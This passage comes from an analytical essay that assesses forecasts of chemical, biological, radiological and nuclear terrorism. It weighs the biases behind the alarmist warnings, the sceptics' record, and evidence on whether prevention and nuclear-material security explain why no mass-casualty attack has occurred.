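Vivid scenarios are one likely cause. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, because each added step can fail, as in Mueller's chain of obstacles.

Carter and colleagues opened their 1998 article with a section called "Imagining the transforming event". Other groups ran exercises such as Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, in which former officials acted out a response to a smallpox attack. Leitenberg, in *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), describes such portrayals as ranging from very highly exaggerated to "hysterical". The evidence that these scenarios distorted the forecasts is circumstantial. Officials saw them, but nobody has shown that a particular forecaster raised an estimate because of one.

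There is better evidence that people confused what was possible with what was likely. In February 2005 James Loy, the deputy secretary of homeland security, said that "any attack of any kind could occur at any time". This is true but gives no idea of what to expect. *Nuclear fears*, Michael Levi's review of a book by Brian Jenkins in Issues in Science and Technology, retells a story about an American panel that raised the alarm over nuclear terrorism in the 1960s. When Jenkins asked the chairman which groups had worried the panel, he replied that it had "no particular terrorists in mind". Levi also notes that analysts were reluctant to rule anything out, even "red mercury", a supposed super-weapon ingredient that most of them considered nonsense.

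Government assessments had a similar weakness. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the official US study of bioterrorism risk emphasised severe scenarios and capabilities, and gave little weight to what was known about terrorists' intentions. Officials therefore couldn't use it to judge how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or natural disease.

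The sociologist Frank Furedi calls this way of thinking "possibilistic". His *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* argues that people increasingly treat what could go wrong as what probably will. Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* similarly complains that people fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination and then act on it. Furedi uses the Graham-Talent commission as an example, but he overstates its warning. He reports it as saying that a biological attack on the United States was likely by 2013, when the commission had forecast a biological or nuclear attack somewhere in the world.

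It is a mistake to ask only what terrorists can do and not also, as Pinker does, how many capable people want to kill on that scale.

Estimates also rose after a shock. In autumn 2001, officials expected a second wave of attacks. Rudy Giuliani, who was mayor of New York then, said in 2005 that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens" more. In late 2003, almost three-quarters of a group of more than 200 business and government executives thought a major attack on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. A similar share expected it to be worse than the 2001 attacks and possibly to involve weapons of mass destruction. When the 2004 presidential election passed without an attack, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman and others suggested that the months after it might be more dangerous than those before.

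The fear was still widespread in 2006, when 79 percent of 116 foreign policy experts surveyed thought an attack on the scale of September 2001 was at least somewhat likely in the United States by the end of 2011. In *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012), Mueller calls this a 79 percent error rate. That is unfair to most of the 79 percent. The 9 percent who said "certain" were wrong, but the 41 percent who said "somewhat likely" may have meant little more than an even chance. Still, about four-fifths of a well-informed group leaned toward expecting such an attack, even though none since 2001 had come anywhere near that scale.

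The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, and journalists and commissions then ask them how serious it is. The best evidence for this is indirect. In the 2024 survey on nuclear catastrophe, the median expert's probability was five times the median superforecaster's, though nobody yet knows which group is right.

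Finally, officials suffer much less for a false alarm than for a missed attack. Michael Sheehan, a former counter-terrorism official in New York, said that it's "always safer to predict the worst", because people rarely hold exaggerators to account. Levi makes the same point about analysts, whom nobody blames for the unnecessary wars or lost liberties that exaggeration can cause. Experiments suggest that officials are right to fear blame. People blame them for an attack according to how severe and upsetting it was, and a reminder that the attack had been unlikely makes no difference.

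The effect on warnings can be large. Suppose a missed attack would cost an official 100 times as much as a false alarm, and let p be the chance of an attack. Staying silent has an expected cost of 100p, and giving a warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. Warning is the cheaper choice whenever

p > 1/101, or about 1 percent.

An official in this position can be honest and still give 99 false alarms for every correct warning. Listeners can infer from the warning only that the official thinks the chance is above about 1 percent.

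Politicians can also gain from fear. RAND's *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2008) cites a poll in which two in five Americans thought terrorists would probably explode a nuclear bomb in an American city within five years. Jenkins, its author, blames this partly on "a relentless message of fear from Washington" that could serve political agendas. But an incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that any particular person did. Allison bet a small amount of his own money on his forecast, which suggests that he believed it.

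### Errors in the other direction

Some of the same habits can make people underestimate a threat, as Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, argued in 2011. He thought that mental shortcuts affected experts as well as the public. He divided the field into optimists such as Mueller and Leitenberg, pessimists such as Allison and Carter, and pragmatists in between. All three groups relied on the same few cases but reached very different conclusions. Koblentz could name only two prominent specialists who had changed camps, Hoffman and Jessica Stern, and both had moved to the middle.

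The record includes some serious underestimates. Laqueur assumed that future hijackers would want to land, as earlier ones had, and the Japanese police failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo. A sceptic who expects the next 30 years to resemble the last 30 could make the same mistake as Laqueur.

The biases don't necessarily cancel out, though. Woocher (2008), reviewing psychological research relevant to conflict early warning, concludes that analysts will tend to overestimate risks. The public forecasts of large CBRN attacks fit that pattern. The worst underestimates concerned a group that few people were watching and a method that few had considered.

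### Warnings as a call to action

Defenders can reply that the warnings were meant to prevent an attack, not to get a good Brier score. Woocher's review gives this some support, because it also finds that policymakers tend to resist preventive action and would rather risk a larger loss later than accept a smaller, certain one now. If so, a warning that an attack is "more likely than not" can get a meeting with the president even when a careful estimate of 5 percent might achieve nothing.

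Allison's 2004 book got attention. He says that both candidates in that year's presidential election called nuclear terrorism the most serious threat to national security. Barack Obama read the book as a senator and later made the issue a priority as president. Governments later shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors that had used weapons-usable uranium. Allison can't show that his 51 percent estimate caused any of this, and other people were campaigning for the same measures. But if the estimate helped even slightly, it may have done more good than an accurate one that nobody noticed.

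The defence that a warning was meant as a call to action is most convincing for people like Manningham-Buller, who gave no number. It is harder to apply to Allison, who calls himself a leading advocate of "betable propositions" and offered odds of 51 to 49. Because he bet on the number as a probability, he can't fairly ask people to treat it as a call to action when he loses.

A number chosen to get attention also causes trouble for anyone who later takes it literally. Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Neither figure is a yearly chance. The higher one is Allison's for a whole decade, and the lower one is Mueller's for a single attempt. If the chance really were 51 percent a year, the chance over ten years would be

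1 − (1 − 0.51)^10 = 0.999.

The misreading turns a slightly better than even chance into near certainty. Downes and Hobbs make this mistake even though their article is about the misuse of such numbers. They also note that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism appear in government testimony, where a similar mistake could affect policy.

Even someone who gets the period right can count the severity of an attack twice. Suppose an analyst believes the chance is 5 percent but says 50 because the consequences would be terrible. A planner then multiplies 50 percent by Bunn's estimated cost of $4 trillion and gets an expected loss of $2 trillion, ten times what 5 percent would give. As a result, the planner may take money from measures against more likely dangers.

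*Danger Zone*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, recommends a Bayesian method that would avoid this. Analysts state how likely each threat is, update that estimate as evidence arrives, and separately record how much would be lost under each possible response. They can then argue for expensive precautions against an unlikely attack without pretending it is likely.

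## The sceptics and their critics

Many specialists never expected the attacks that Graham Allison, William Perry and the Graham-Talent commission forecast. Ackerman writes in *Defining Knowledge Gaps within CBRN Terrorism Research* that most scholars analysed the danger soberly, while the news media presented alarmist scenarios. A smaller group of sceptics argued that WMD terrorism was very unlikely and that the warnings did harm. Their forecasts have mostly proved more accurate than the warnings, but some of their reasons have not held up.

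### Terrorists prefer simple weapons

When Brian Jenkins presented his first paper on nuclear terrorism in 1975, experts were debating whether terrorists could build a bomb if they had the material. He recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that weapon designers tended to think so, while the people who built bombs were more doubtful. Jenkins was no expert on weapons, so he looked at motives. He noticed that terrorists weren't doing as much damage as they could with the means they already had. They seemed to fear that a massacre would drive away supporters, split the group and provoke a backlash they might not survive.

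Jenkins (1977) accepted in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* that nuclear terrorism was possible and that some groups had the resources for it or could get them. But he saw "no inexorable progression" from groups that might do it to groups that would.

In the 1990s Bruce Hoffman argued that terrorists tend to be radical in their politics but conservative in their methods, and keep to guns and bombs. In spring 2000 Cameron wrote in *WMD Terrorism in the United States* that people who wanted to cause extensive casualties had usually used conventional weapons, and that there was "good reason to think that this trend will continue". About 18 months later, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people without any CBRN weapon.

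A technical education doesn't seem to change this preference for conventional weapons. In 2006 Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, from the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 to the London bombings of 2005. Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that all the masterminds had university degrees, and that more than half of the jihadists who had been to university held scientific or technical degrees. He takes this as a sign that terrorists could master new technology. But all five attacks used bombs or hijacked aircraft, so the study also shows technically trained people choosing conventional weapons. Because it covers only major attacks that succeeded, it would have missed anyone who tried to use unconventional weapons and failed.

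One reply is Mowatt-Larssen's point that al-Qaeda picked weapons to suit its targets. He says analysts who judged threats by their difficulty might well have ruled out the September 2001 attacks. RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017) adds that if police had arrested the hijackers a week earlier, people might have dismissed their plan as far-fetched. The example is a good reason not to assume that nobody will try something difficult. It is less persuasive about CBRN weapons, because the hijackers took over working aircraft and didn't have to build anything.

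Some groups have completed difficult engineering projects. Ackerman and Jacome mention the Provisional IRA's home-made mortars and the submarines that FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, built in the jungle. They think a group can succeed at such projects if it has money, expertise, a safe place to work and a willingness to learn. But the IRA and FARC had a regular use for what they built and could improve it over time, while a group planning one unprecedented attack gets much less practice.

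### The weapons are hard to make

Milton Leitenberg thought that officials confused vulnerability with threat. His example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009) is the July 2008 congressional testimony of Jeffrey Runge, a homeland security official. Runge illustrated the "current biological threat environment" with the effects an attack might have on a city like Providence, Rhode Island. A model of such an attack can estimate how many people a high-quality weapon would kill, but it doesn't show that any terrorist could make one.

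Leitenberg bases his own case on the few groups that tried to develop biological weapons. In his view no terrorist organisation, including Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, had mastered even the most elementary microbiology. He also found no evidence that any government had helped terrorists with biological weapons.

American intelligence agencies had probably overestimated governments' biological weapons programmes too. In 2001 officials counted 13 countries with offensive programmes, but by 2008 the number had apparently fallen to six. Some of the countries dropped from the list may once have had real programmes, so the fall may not all have been correction. Still, if the agencies had trouble counting state programmes, their impressions of secret terrorist ones deserve at least as much doubt.

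Jonathan Tucker and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who both studied biological weapons programmes, stressed tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and can't learn just from reading. Aum's experience supports their argument. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, but according to Bleek he lacked practical experience with bacteria.

The reply that groups can learn from failure often draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the cult by Richard Danzig, Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this", CNAS reported. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be a sign of a more successful one to come.

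The evidence for persistence is better than the evidence for learning. Aum did move to chemical weapons, which worked. But in biology, after failing with botulinum toxin and anthrax, it went back to botulinum toxin in 1993 and failed again. Danzig's team also found that the cult's leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Shoko Asahara. A group learns slowly if its members are afraid to report failures, and a violent cult with an all-powerful leader is likely to have that problem.

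The anthrax letters are a more serious problem for the sceptics. The incompetence of terrorist groups is not evidence that a trained insider like Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect, would fail. Leitenberg acknowledged in 2018 that the letters were the "one outstanding exception" to his account, and he had earlier concluded that they changed the assessment of who was most dangerous. He was right, but this means his evidence supports a low estimate for outside groups more than a low estimate overall.

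His argument about nuclear weapons relied partly on authority. During a dispute in the magazine Foreign Policy, he consulted four or five weapons experts with the highest security clearances. All agreed that building a bomb would not be simple for a small group, even with enough highly enriched uranium. The experts are anonymous, and many people who worried about nuclear terrorism would have agreed with them on this point.

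### Mass killing can defeat a group's aims

Ehud Sprinzak, an Israeli political scientist, thought the sceptics' best argument was about motive. *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (Sprinzak 1998) replied to officials such as William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had said that the question was "no longer if this will happen, but when". According to Sprinzak, such warnings assumed that anyone with a college science education could make a weapon of mass destruction and that the world was full of fanatics eager to use one. He largely accepted the first assumption, at least for the few terrorists who could overcome the practical difficulties, but called the second "utterly false".

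Sprinzak argued that most terrorists have political goals, want public sympathy and hope to live long enough to benefit from their attacks. He also argued that they become violent gradually. A group usually publishes its ideas and commits smaller crimes before it kills civilians, which gives the police time to notice. Aum had done all of this, so he saw the Tokyo attack as a colossal failure by the Japanese authorities rather than as proof that such attacks come without warning.

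Sprinzak allowed for three exceptions: apocalyptic cults, groups that had suffered or expected annihilation, and small alienated cells. His example of the second was the Avengers, about 50 young Jews who had fought the Nazis as partisans and who planned in 1945 to poison the water supply of four German cities in revenge. Technical problems stopped them, though some members later poisoned the food of more than 2,000 imprisoned SS men. Sprinzak doubted that the small cells would have the skill to cause mass destruction. He left out Hamas and Hezbollah because he thought their leaders understood that a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would destroy their movements.

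Sprinzak also left out al-Qaeda, which had bombed two American embassies in Africa that August and didn't fit any of his exceptions very well. It had political goals and supporters to keep, but it still wanted to kill thousands of Americans. Groups that care about survival can also misjudge what will threaten it. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023 and brought on a devastating war, although they used conventional weapons.

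Jenkins saw the weakness in this kind of argument earlier than most. According to *Catastrophe Update*, Hoffman challenged Jenkins's 1975 maxim that terrorists want people watching, not dead, almost 20 years later. In 2007, Jenkins said that the restraints of the 1970s had never been universal or permanent and had begun to erode in the 1980s.

Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda sustained its intent. He describes it as the only group known to have taken a long-term, systematic approach to mass-casualty weapons, with its most senior leaders in charge. But he also says that its nuclear and biological efforts were concentrated in the years before September 2001, and that its later threats may have been sabre-rattling. Leitenberg found no sign that al-Qaeda resumed its biological work after December 2001. The evidence therefore shows a serious effort lasting several years, followed by a much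 longer period in which the leaders mostly talked.

Mowatt-Larssen answers that analysts too easily treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. This argument has some merit. The Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda’s Anthrax Program Was A Threat Too*, a reply to Bergen, points out that when Malaysia arrested Yazid Sufaat, the authorities didn't know he was al-Qaeda's chief anthrax scientist. But if hidden plots had been common and competent, at least one would probably have produced a large attack by now.

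The argument about motive explains why most groups have shown little interest in these weapons. It can't set an upper limit on the risk, because a single exception is enough to cause a catastrophe. Within three years of Sprinzak's article, al-Qaeda had shown that it was willing to kill on that scale.

### The harm done by alarm

Between the anthrax letters and 2009, the US government authorised $57 billion for defence against biological weapons. Leitenberg compared this spending with the toll of influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year. The number of licensed vaccine manufacturers in the United States had fallen from 26 in 1967 to six in 2005, and in 2008 health agencies had to ration rabies vaccine. Meanwhile the government had spent about $1 billion on vaccines and drugs against anthrax. He thought much of the biodefence money would have done more good if spent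 on a plant to make influenza vaccine.

Sceptics also suspected the motives of people who benefited from the warnings. Sprinzak noted that William Crowe, a former chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, sat on the board of an investment firm that had just bought the only maker of an anthrax vaccine. Hoffman said that bioterrorism was becoming "a cash cow". Such interests are a reason to check the warnings more carefully, though they don't make the warnings false.

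Allison and Bunn reply that even a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a lot of spending. Whether this works for biodefence depends mostly on how large an attack one has in mind. Suppose that saving a life is worth $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators assume, and that the $57 billion has no other benefits. An attack that killed 13,000 people, as in the Graham-Talent commission's anthrax scenario, would cost $130 billion in lives. To pay for itself, the spending would have to reduce the chance of that attack by

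57 / 130 = 0.44, or 44 percentage points.

If the attack would kill a million people, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough to justify the spending. So the spending looks quite reasonable against a catastrophe that no terrorist has come close to causing, but wasteful against an attack like those in most official scenarios.

Leitenberg's comparison with past deaths is also too simple. His own case for influenza vaccine relied partly on an estimate that a severe future pandemic could kill more than 70 million people. Influenza vaccine is a better use of the money because such pandemics have happened before, while bioterrorism has no comparable base rate. Estimates of the death toll in 1918 go as high as 100 million.

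The other charge is that the warnings encouraged terrorists' interest in the weapons. Leitenberg cites Ayman al-Zawahiri's message of April 1999, in which al-Zawahiri credits "the enemy" with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. Leitenberg also quotes Jenkins as saying, "We invented nuclear terror." Leitenberg wrote that if terrorists ever succeed with a biological weapon, the scaremongers will deserve much of the blame.

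Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence, but it is one message from one group, and al-Qaeda might have become interested anyway after the Tokyo attack. Ackerman and Jacome think a successful attack would encourage imitators more than anything else would, because it would prove that such an attack is possible. Governments also can't prepare hospitals or secure laboratories without saying anything about the threat. The sceptics' advice is easier to follow if it only means not telling the public that such weapons are easy to make.

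Hoaxes are a more certain harm. Cameron wrote that people with a grudge learned from fearful news coverage that a single word could cause huge disruption. Their hoaxes then convinced the public and the government that the danger was growing.

### Ackerman's middle position

In 2018 Ackerman and Jacome judged that most terrorists were incapable of WMD terrorism. They saw only a few scenarios in which terrorists could acquire or create a true weapon of mass destruction, such as sabotaging an industrial site near a city or, very improbably, capturing a finished weapon from a state. They believed that governments could prevent these scenarios by maintaining existing security measures.

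They also expected technology to make the problem worse. In their view, a technology becomes a threat only when a particular group notices it, wants it and manages to use it. Few groups are likely to do all three, so it is often better to watch those few than to restrict a technology that many people use for good reasons. Controls on the technology itself make more sense if many groups could easily adopt it.

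This sensibly combines the arguments about motive and difficulty without treating all terrorists alike. Their evidence that the threat "is not decreasing" is less convincing. They report that the share of high-concern cases rose from 47 percent before 2011 to 70 percent afterwards, but they count only 38 cases since 2012, out of 517 since 1990. On those figures, the number of high-concern cases fell from about ten a year to about five.

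Leitenberg, oddly, lists Ackerman with Allison and Richard Lugar among those who published surveys predicting a mass-casualty attack, but the 2018 article is much closer to Leitenberg's view than to Allison's. Leitenberg and the article both say that terrorists lack the ability to carry out such an attack, and they differ mainly over how long that will last.

### The sceptics' record

The sceptics made fewer precise forecasts than their opponents. The table shows their main dated statements and what had happened by December 2026.

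| Statement | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, 1975 | Terrorists want many people watching, not many dead | Failed as a general rule by September 2001 |
| Jenkins, 1976 | A nuclear explosion is among the least likely terrorist threats | Held |
| Jenkins, 1985 | Terrorists are unlikely to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Failed, except for nuclear weapons |
| Sprinzak, 1998 | A massive CBRN attack is "not even likely" | Held |
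| Sprinzak, 1998 | Police can identify the vast majority of terrorist groups well in advance | Of no help with the anthrax letters |
| Sprinzak, 1998 | A small chemical or biological attack will cause widespread panic | Largely held in 2001 |
| Cameron, 2000 | Terrorists who want mass casualties will keep using conventional weapons | Held |
| Bergen, 2008 | Terrorists who want attention will keep using conventional means | Held |
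| Mueller, about 2009 | The chance of terrorists getting nuclear weapons is "almost vanishingly small" | Held |
| Leitenberg, 2009 | No terrorist group is likely to be a capable biological attacker for years | Held |
| Leitenberg, 2009 | A mass-casualty biological attack "may well happen sooner rather than later" | Has not happened |
| Leitenberg, 2018 | The threat is "very low" for all four kinds of weapon | Held |

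The 1976 statement is from Jenkins's *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), and the 1985 statement is from a report that the Los Angeles Times (1985) summarised. The 1985 statement was doubtful even then, only a year after the restaurant poisonings in Oregon, and Aum's sarin attacks later contradicted it. Jenkins was thinking mainly of groups with political aims, but if we read him as strictly as we read Clinton or Allison in this record, he was right only about nuclear weapons.

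*WMD terrorism fears are overblown* (Bergen, 2008) was a reply to the Graham-Talent commission within days of its report, so it can be compared directly with the commission's forecast. Bergen was right about the five years that followed. Security Management's *Nuclear Threat* covered a Cato Institute discussion of the same report, where Mueller spoke. Another speaker, Jim Walsh of MIT, put the risk "somewhere in between" near certainty and near impossibility. That range includes nearly every possible probability, so he was almost bound to be right.

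Leitenberg's article argued against alarm, so it is strange that he warned in it that an attack might come "sooner rather than later". He reasoned that constant publicity would eventually persuade terrorists to try, but he also wrote that no group was likely to have the necessary capabilities for years. So far, the publicity has not been enough to overcome the difficulty of acquiring them.

None of these statements has both a deadline and a probability, so a Brier score needs some guesswork. If "not even likely" meant a 20 percent chance over ten years, Sprinzak scores 0.04, the same as Lugar's median expert on a nuclear attack. If he meant 5 percent, he scores 0.0025. The sceptics beat Allison and Perry on any reasonable reading, but saying that a rare event won't happen soon is the easier forecast. Suppose the true chance of a mass-casualty CBRN attack was 20 percent in every decade, which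 is high enough to worry any government. Someone who said "not in the next ten years" at the start of three successive decades would have been right every time with a probability of

0.8³ = 0.51.

Cameron deserves more credit than this, because he said what terrorists would do instead. The attacks of September 2001 could have proved him wrong but confirmed his prediction. Sprinzak also deserves some credit for predicting that the real danger was panic after a small incident. He expected a few dozen deaths and the anthrax letters killed five, but he described the reaction fairly well.

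In 2026 Bergen still thought that high barriers had kept terrorists from true weapons of mass destruction, but he now expected AI and synthetic biology to lower them. He said the new warnings feel less like hype because they come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, since company leaders also have interests and can also be wrong. His better reason is that a low estimate based on the difficulty of the task should rise if the task becomes easier. The same applies to Leitenberg's estimate. Sprinzak's doesn't depend much on difficulty, because he thought hardly anyone would want to carry out such an attack. However, al-Qaeda had already shown the limits of that argument.

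## Did prevention stop the attacks?

The sceptics think there has been no large CBRN attack because the weapons are difficult to work with or because few people want to use them. Many of those who gave the warnings think it is because governments took the danger seriously and reduced it. Allison asks whether the world has just been lucky since 2004 or has made an attack less likely.

### The prevention paradox

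An attack was unlikely both if the danger was always small and if it was large but governments stopped it, so the absence of an attack can't show which is true. Under what is called the prevention paradox, successful prevention removes the evidence that the danger was real.

Suppose the chance of 30 quiet years was 95 percent if the danger was small, 90 percent if it was serious but governments dealt with it well, and 20 percent if it was serious and governments achieved little. Thirty quiet years would then favour the first explanation over the second by only 95 to 90, but would favour either of them over the third by more than four to one.

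People had much the same argument about the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Quiggin (2005) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money had been wasted or at least misdirected. The Quiet Babylon blog post *Averting Disaster* asks how anyone would know, since an overblown response and a successful one look so similar afterwards. Furedi discusses the bug and terrorism together, as two cases in which precaution made people more anxious.

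The Y2K bug reached every country on the same night, so people could compare organisations that had prepared thoroughly with those that had hardly prepared. There is no equally clean comparison for terrorism, but other evidence can still be checked. If prevention made the difference, police should have caught some groups that were close to succeeding, and some nuclear smugglers should have had terrorist customers. Attacks should also have been more common where nobody was guarding the material or watching the group.

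### How far the plots had got

There is no good public count of serious plots that the authorities broke up, or of how far each had got. Of Ackerman and Jacome's 517 cases, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear, with some counted in more than one category. They believe many were meant to kill on a mass scale, but they don't say how many the police stopped. In Binder's newer version of the database, the 309 events that fell short of an attempted attack include abandoned plots as well as ones that police broke up.

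Several of the best-known cases are weak evidence that prevention worked. Al-Zawahiri, not the police, called off the planned gas attack on the New York subway. The ricin arrests stopped people from using a poison that, according to CTC Sentinel, terrorists have almost always failed to use effectively. The chlorine bombers American forces hunted down in Iraq were killing hardly anyone with the gas. In these cases the authorities probably prevented some small attacks rather than a mass killing.

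Al-Qaeda's own programmes are better evidence. The invasion of Afghanistan ended the anthrax work before the group had a usable weapon. The nuclear effort went somewhat beyond conversations with Pakistani scientists. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) describes a CIA team's finding that the effort had its own chief, Abdel Aziz al-Masri, and had got as far as testing ordinary explosives in the desert. In 2002 and 2003, after losing its Afghan bases, al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons.

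Mowatt-Larssen thinks the disruption of these programmes is a likely reason no attack followed. The war certainly deprived al-Qaeda of years of further work. But the group had no nuclear material and probably no dangerous strain of anthrax, so nobody knows whether that work would have produced a weapon.

Good security may also deter people who are never arrested, so arrest counts would miss them. A Russian general confirmed in 2001 that terrorist teams had twice scouted nuclear weapon storage sites whose locations were secret, and the Russian state newspaper reported two more cases involving trains that carried warheads. In November 2015 Belgian police found that Islamic State operatives linked to the Paris attacks had filmed the home of a senior nuclear official for hours, but investigators never established why. These people may have given up after seeing the defences, but scouting a site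 is much easier than attacking it, and they may never have had a plan.

Guards at nuclear sites and laboratory rules also can't explain why the United States had so few large attacks of other kinds. Allison points out that guns, trucks and crowded places are easy to find there, yet no terrorist killed more than 100 people in the country between the September 11 attacks and the end of 2017. Either general counter-terrorism worked well or few capable people were trying, and either would have made a CBRN attack less likely too. Elsewhere, Islamic State killed many people without CBRN weapons. Bunn and colleagues count more than 500 deaths from its attacks in Ankara, Beirut, Paris, Tunis and the Sinai in the few months from October 2015.

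### Stolen nuclear material and its buyers

*Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, 2014) counts 19 credible cases since 1992 in which somebody illegally held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. These cases involved almost 20 kg in total, nearly all of it uranium, and more than 16 kg was stolen and recovered inside Russia. The IAEA (2019), the UN's nuclear agency, lists 14 trafficking cases from 1993 to 2018, down from an earlier total of 16, apparently because it changed how it groups cases. Bunn and colleagues say that no single seizure was large enough for a nuclear explosion.

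The most serious known attempt came in 1998, when workers tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility and the security service stopped them. A Russian official later said the amount was enough for a bomb, while Bunn and colleagues say only that it may have been close to enough. Another article by Zaitseva and Steinhausler gives a total of 39 kg intercepted since 1992, and the 1998 attempt probably accounts for most of the difference from their 20 kg figure. The attempt is the best nuclear example of prevention working, although no public evidence links the workers to a terrorist buyer.

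There is little evidence of terrorists buying stolen nuclear material. *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* (Lee, 2002), a report for the US Congress, found little visible sign of terrorists or rogue states in the market for it. In 2015, *Nuclear Smuggling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still called the evidence of a connection "more elusive".

That year an Associated Press investigation described four sting operations that Moldovan police ran with the FBI over five years. The Times of Israel's *Nuclear smugglers sought terrorist buyers* reported the investigation's finding that the smugglers deliberately sought buyers who were enemies of the West. But informants and undercover police posed as those buyers. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, the FBI privately discounted Moldovan claims that Islamic State was seeking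 the material in the more recent cases.

One Moldovan case may have involved a real buyer. A man from Sudan was in Chisinau when police seized a sample of highly enriched uranium there in 2011. Bunn and colleagues call him a real buyer, but the Center for Public Integrity calls him only a potential one. Al-Qaeda had tried to get uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s and was still active there, but neither account links the man to a terrorist group.

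We can't tell from these cases how many sales succeeded. In the countries around the Black Sea, police and intelligence services made 118 of the 130 interceptions of people trying to profit from nuclear or radioactive material, and border guards made the other 12. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler explain that undercover officers usually pose as buyers and catch smugglers who are still looking for a buyer. A thief who already had a trusted customer would not need to meet them. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Black Market With Suspected Russian Links Seeks Islamic State Extremists* (2015) reported that the Moldovan investigators didn't know whether the gangs had sold anything to extremists. In 2026 the IAEA still had no figure for successful sales, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

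The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard police look. Germany gave up its sting operations after a scandal over plutonium that arrived in Munich on a passenger flight in 1994, and recorded incidents then fell by about half in 1996 and 1997. But stings also prevent sales that nobody counts, because terrorists looking to buy and thieves looking to sell both have good reason to suspect that the other is a policeman.

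### What governments removed

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons in 14 of the 15 new states, by Allison's count, and 3,200 strategic ones in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, "as many as 250" could go astray. The Nunn-Lugar programme helped the new states return all the tactical weapons to Russia and eliminate the strategic ones elsewhere. There is no public evidence that a terrorist ever got one of these weapons.

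According to CSIS, the United States has spent close to $1 billion a year on the whole programme since the 1990s. The Center for Public Integrity gives a much smaller figure, about $4 billion over 25 years, but it covers only tightening control of weapons-usable material in Russia.

President Obama's nuclear security summits, held from 2010 to 2016, set deadlines for removing or securing material elsewhere. Bunn (2021) wrote in *Twenty years after 9/11, terrorists could still go nuclear* that more than half the countries that once had plutonium or highly enriched uranium had got rid of it all, and that there had been no major seizure of nuclear material for a decade. Physics Today reports that incidents involving nuclear material were still in long-term decline in 2025.

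Uranium thefts from Russian nuclear facilities fell from 29 in the 1990s to four between 2000 and about 2012. It is harder to show how much of that drop came from better security. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler credit both two decades of upgrades and training and a stronger economy that left fewer workers desperate for money.

Neither explanation fits the most dangerous thefts very well. The last reported successful theft of highly enriched uranium in Russia was in 1994, but Schmid saw no clear improvement in security as late as 1999, and Russia went through a severe financial crisis in 1998. Thieves may have learned that real buyers were scarce, or some later thefts may never have come to light. A Russian official counted 52 diversions of nuclear material at his ministry's facilities from 1992 to 1995, whereas Zaitseva and Steinhäusler found only 21 thefts in the whole country.

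Bunn told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nuclear terrorism was less likely than at the time of the September 2001 attacks, because al-Qaeda's core was weaker and much nuclear material was better guarded. That seems right, since removing a warhead or a store of uranium eliminates one possible source, whatever terrorists intend. But a fall in risk doesn't show that the risk was ever as high as his estimate of 29 percent over ten years, because a record without attacks could have followed from halving either a small risk or a large one.

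### Where prevention was weak

Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources that could go into a dirty bomb, and these have been much less secure than the material for a nuclear bomb. Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025. About 400 happened during transport, and the material from most of those is still missing. Yet no terrorist is known to have set off a dirty bomb, the attack that Lugar's experts considered most likely.

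Prevention can't be the main reason for this. Ackerman and Jacome suggest that such weapons lack the deadliness and visible violence that terrorists want. The thefts are a little less alarming than they sound, because many stolen radioactive sources are weak and the IAEA reports that authorities recover most of the dangerous ones.

Some bomb material may also have been outside any government's control for decades. Highly enriched uranium disappeared from a research facility in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, during fighting between 1992 and 1997, and is still missing. Police also seized near-identical samples of highly enriched uranium in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Chisinau in 2011. Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the intelligence agencies believed thieves had stolen enough for a bomb from Russia and had been trying to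 sell it since.

If the officials are right, the guards failed completely and the thieves still had great trouble finding a buyer. But each group of sellers had reason to exaggerate what it could supply. Bunn told the Center that small samples like these would have been relatively easy to steal, so there may never have been a larger stock.

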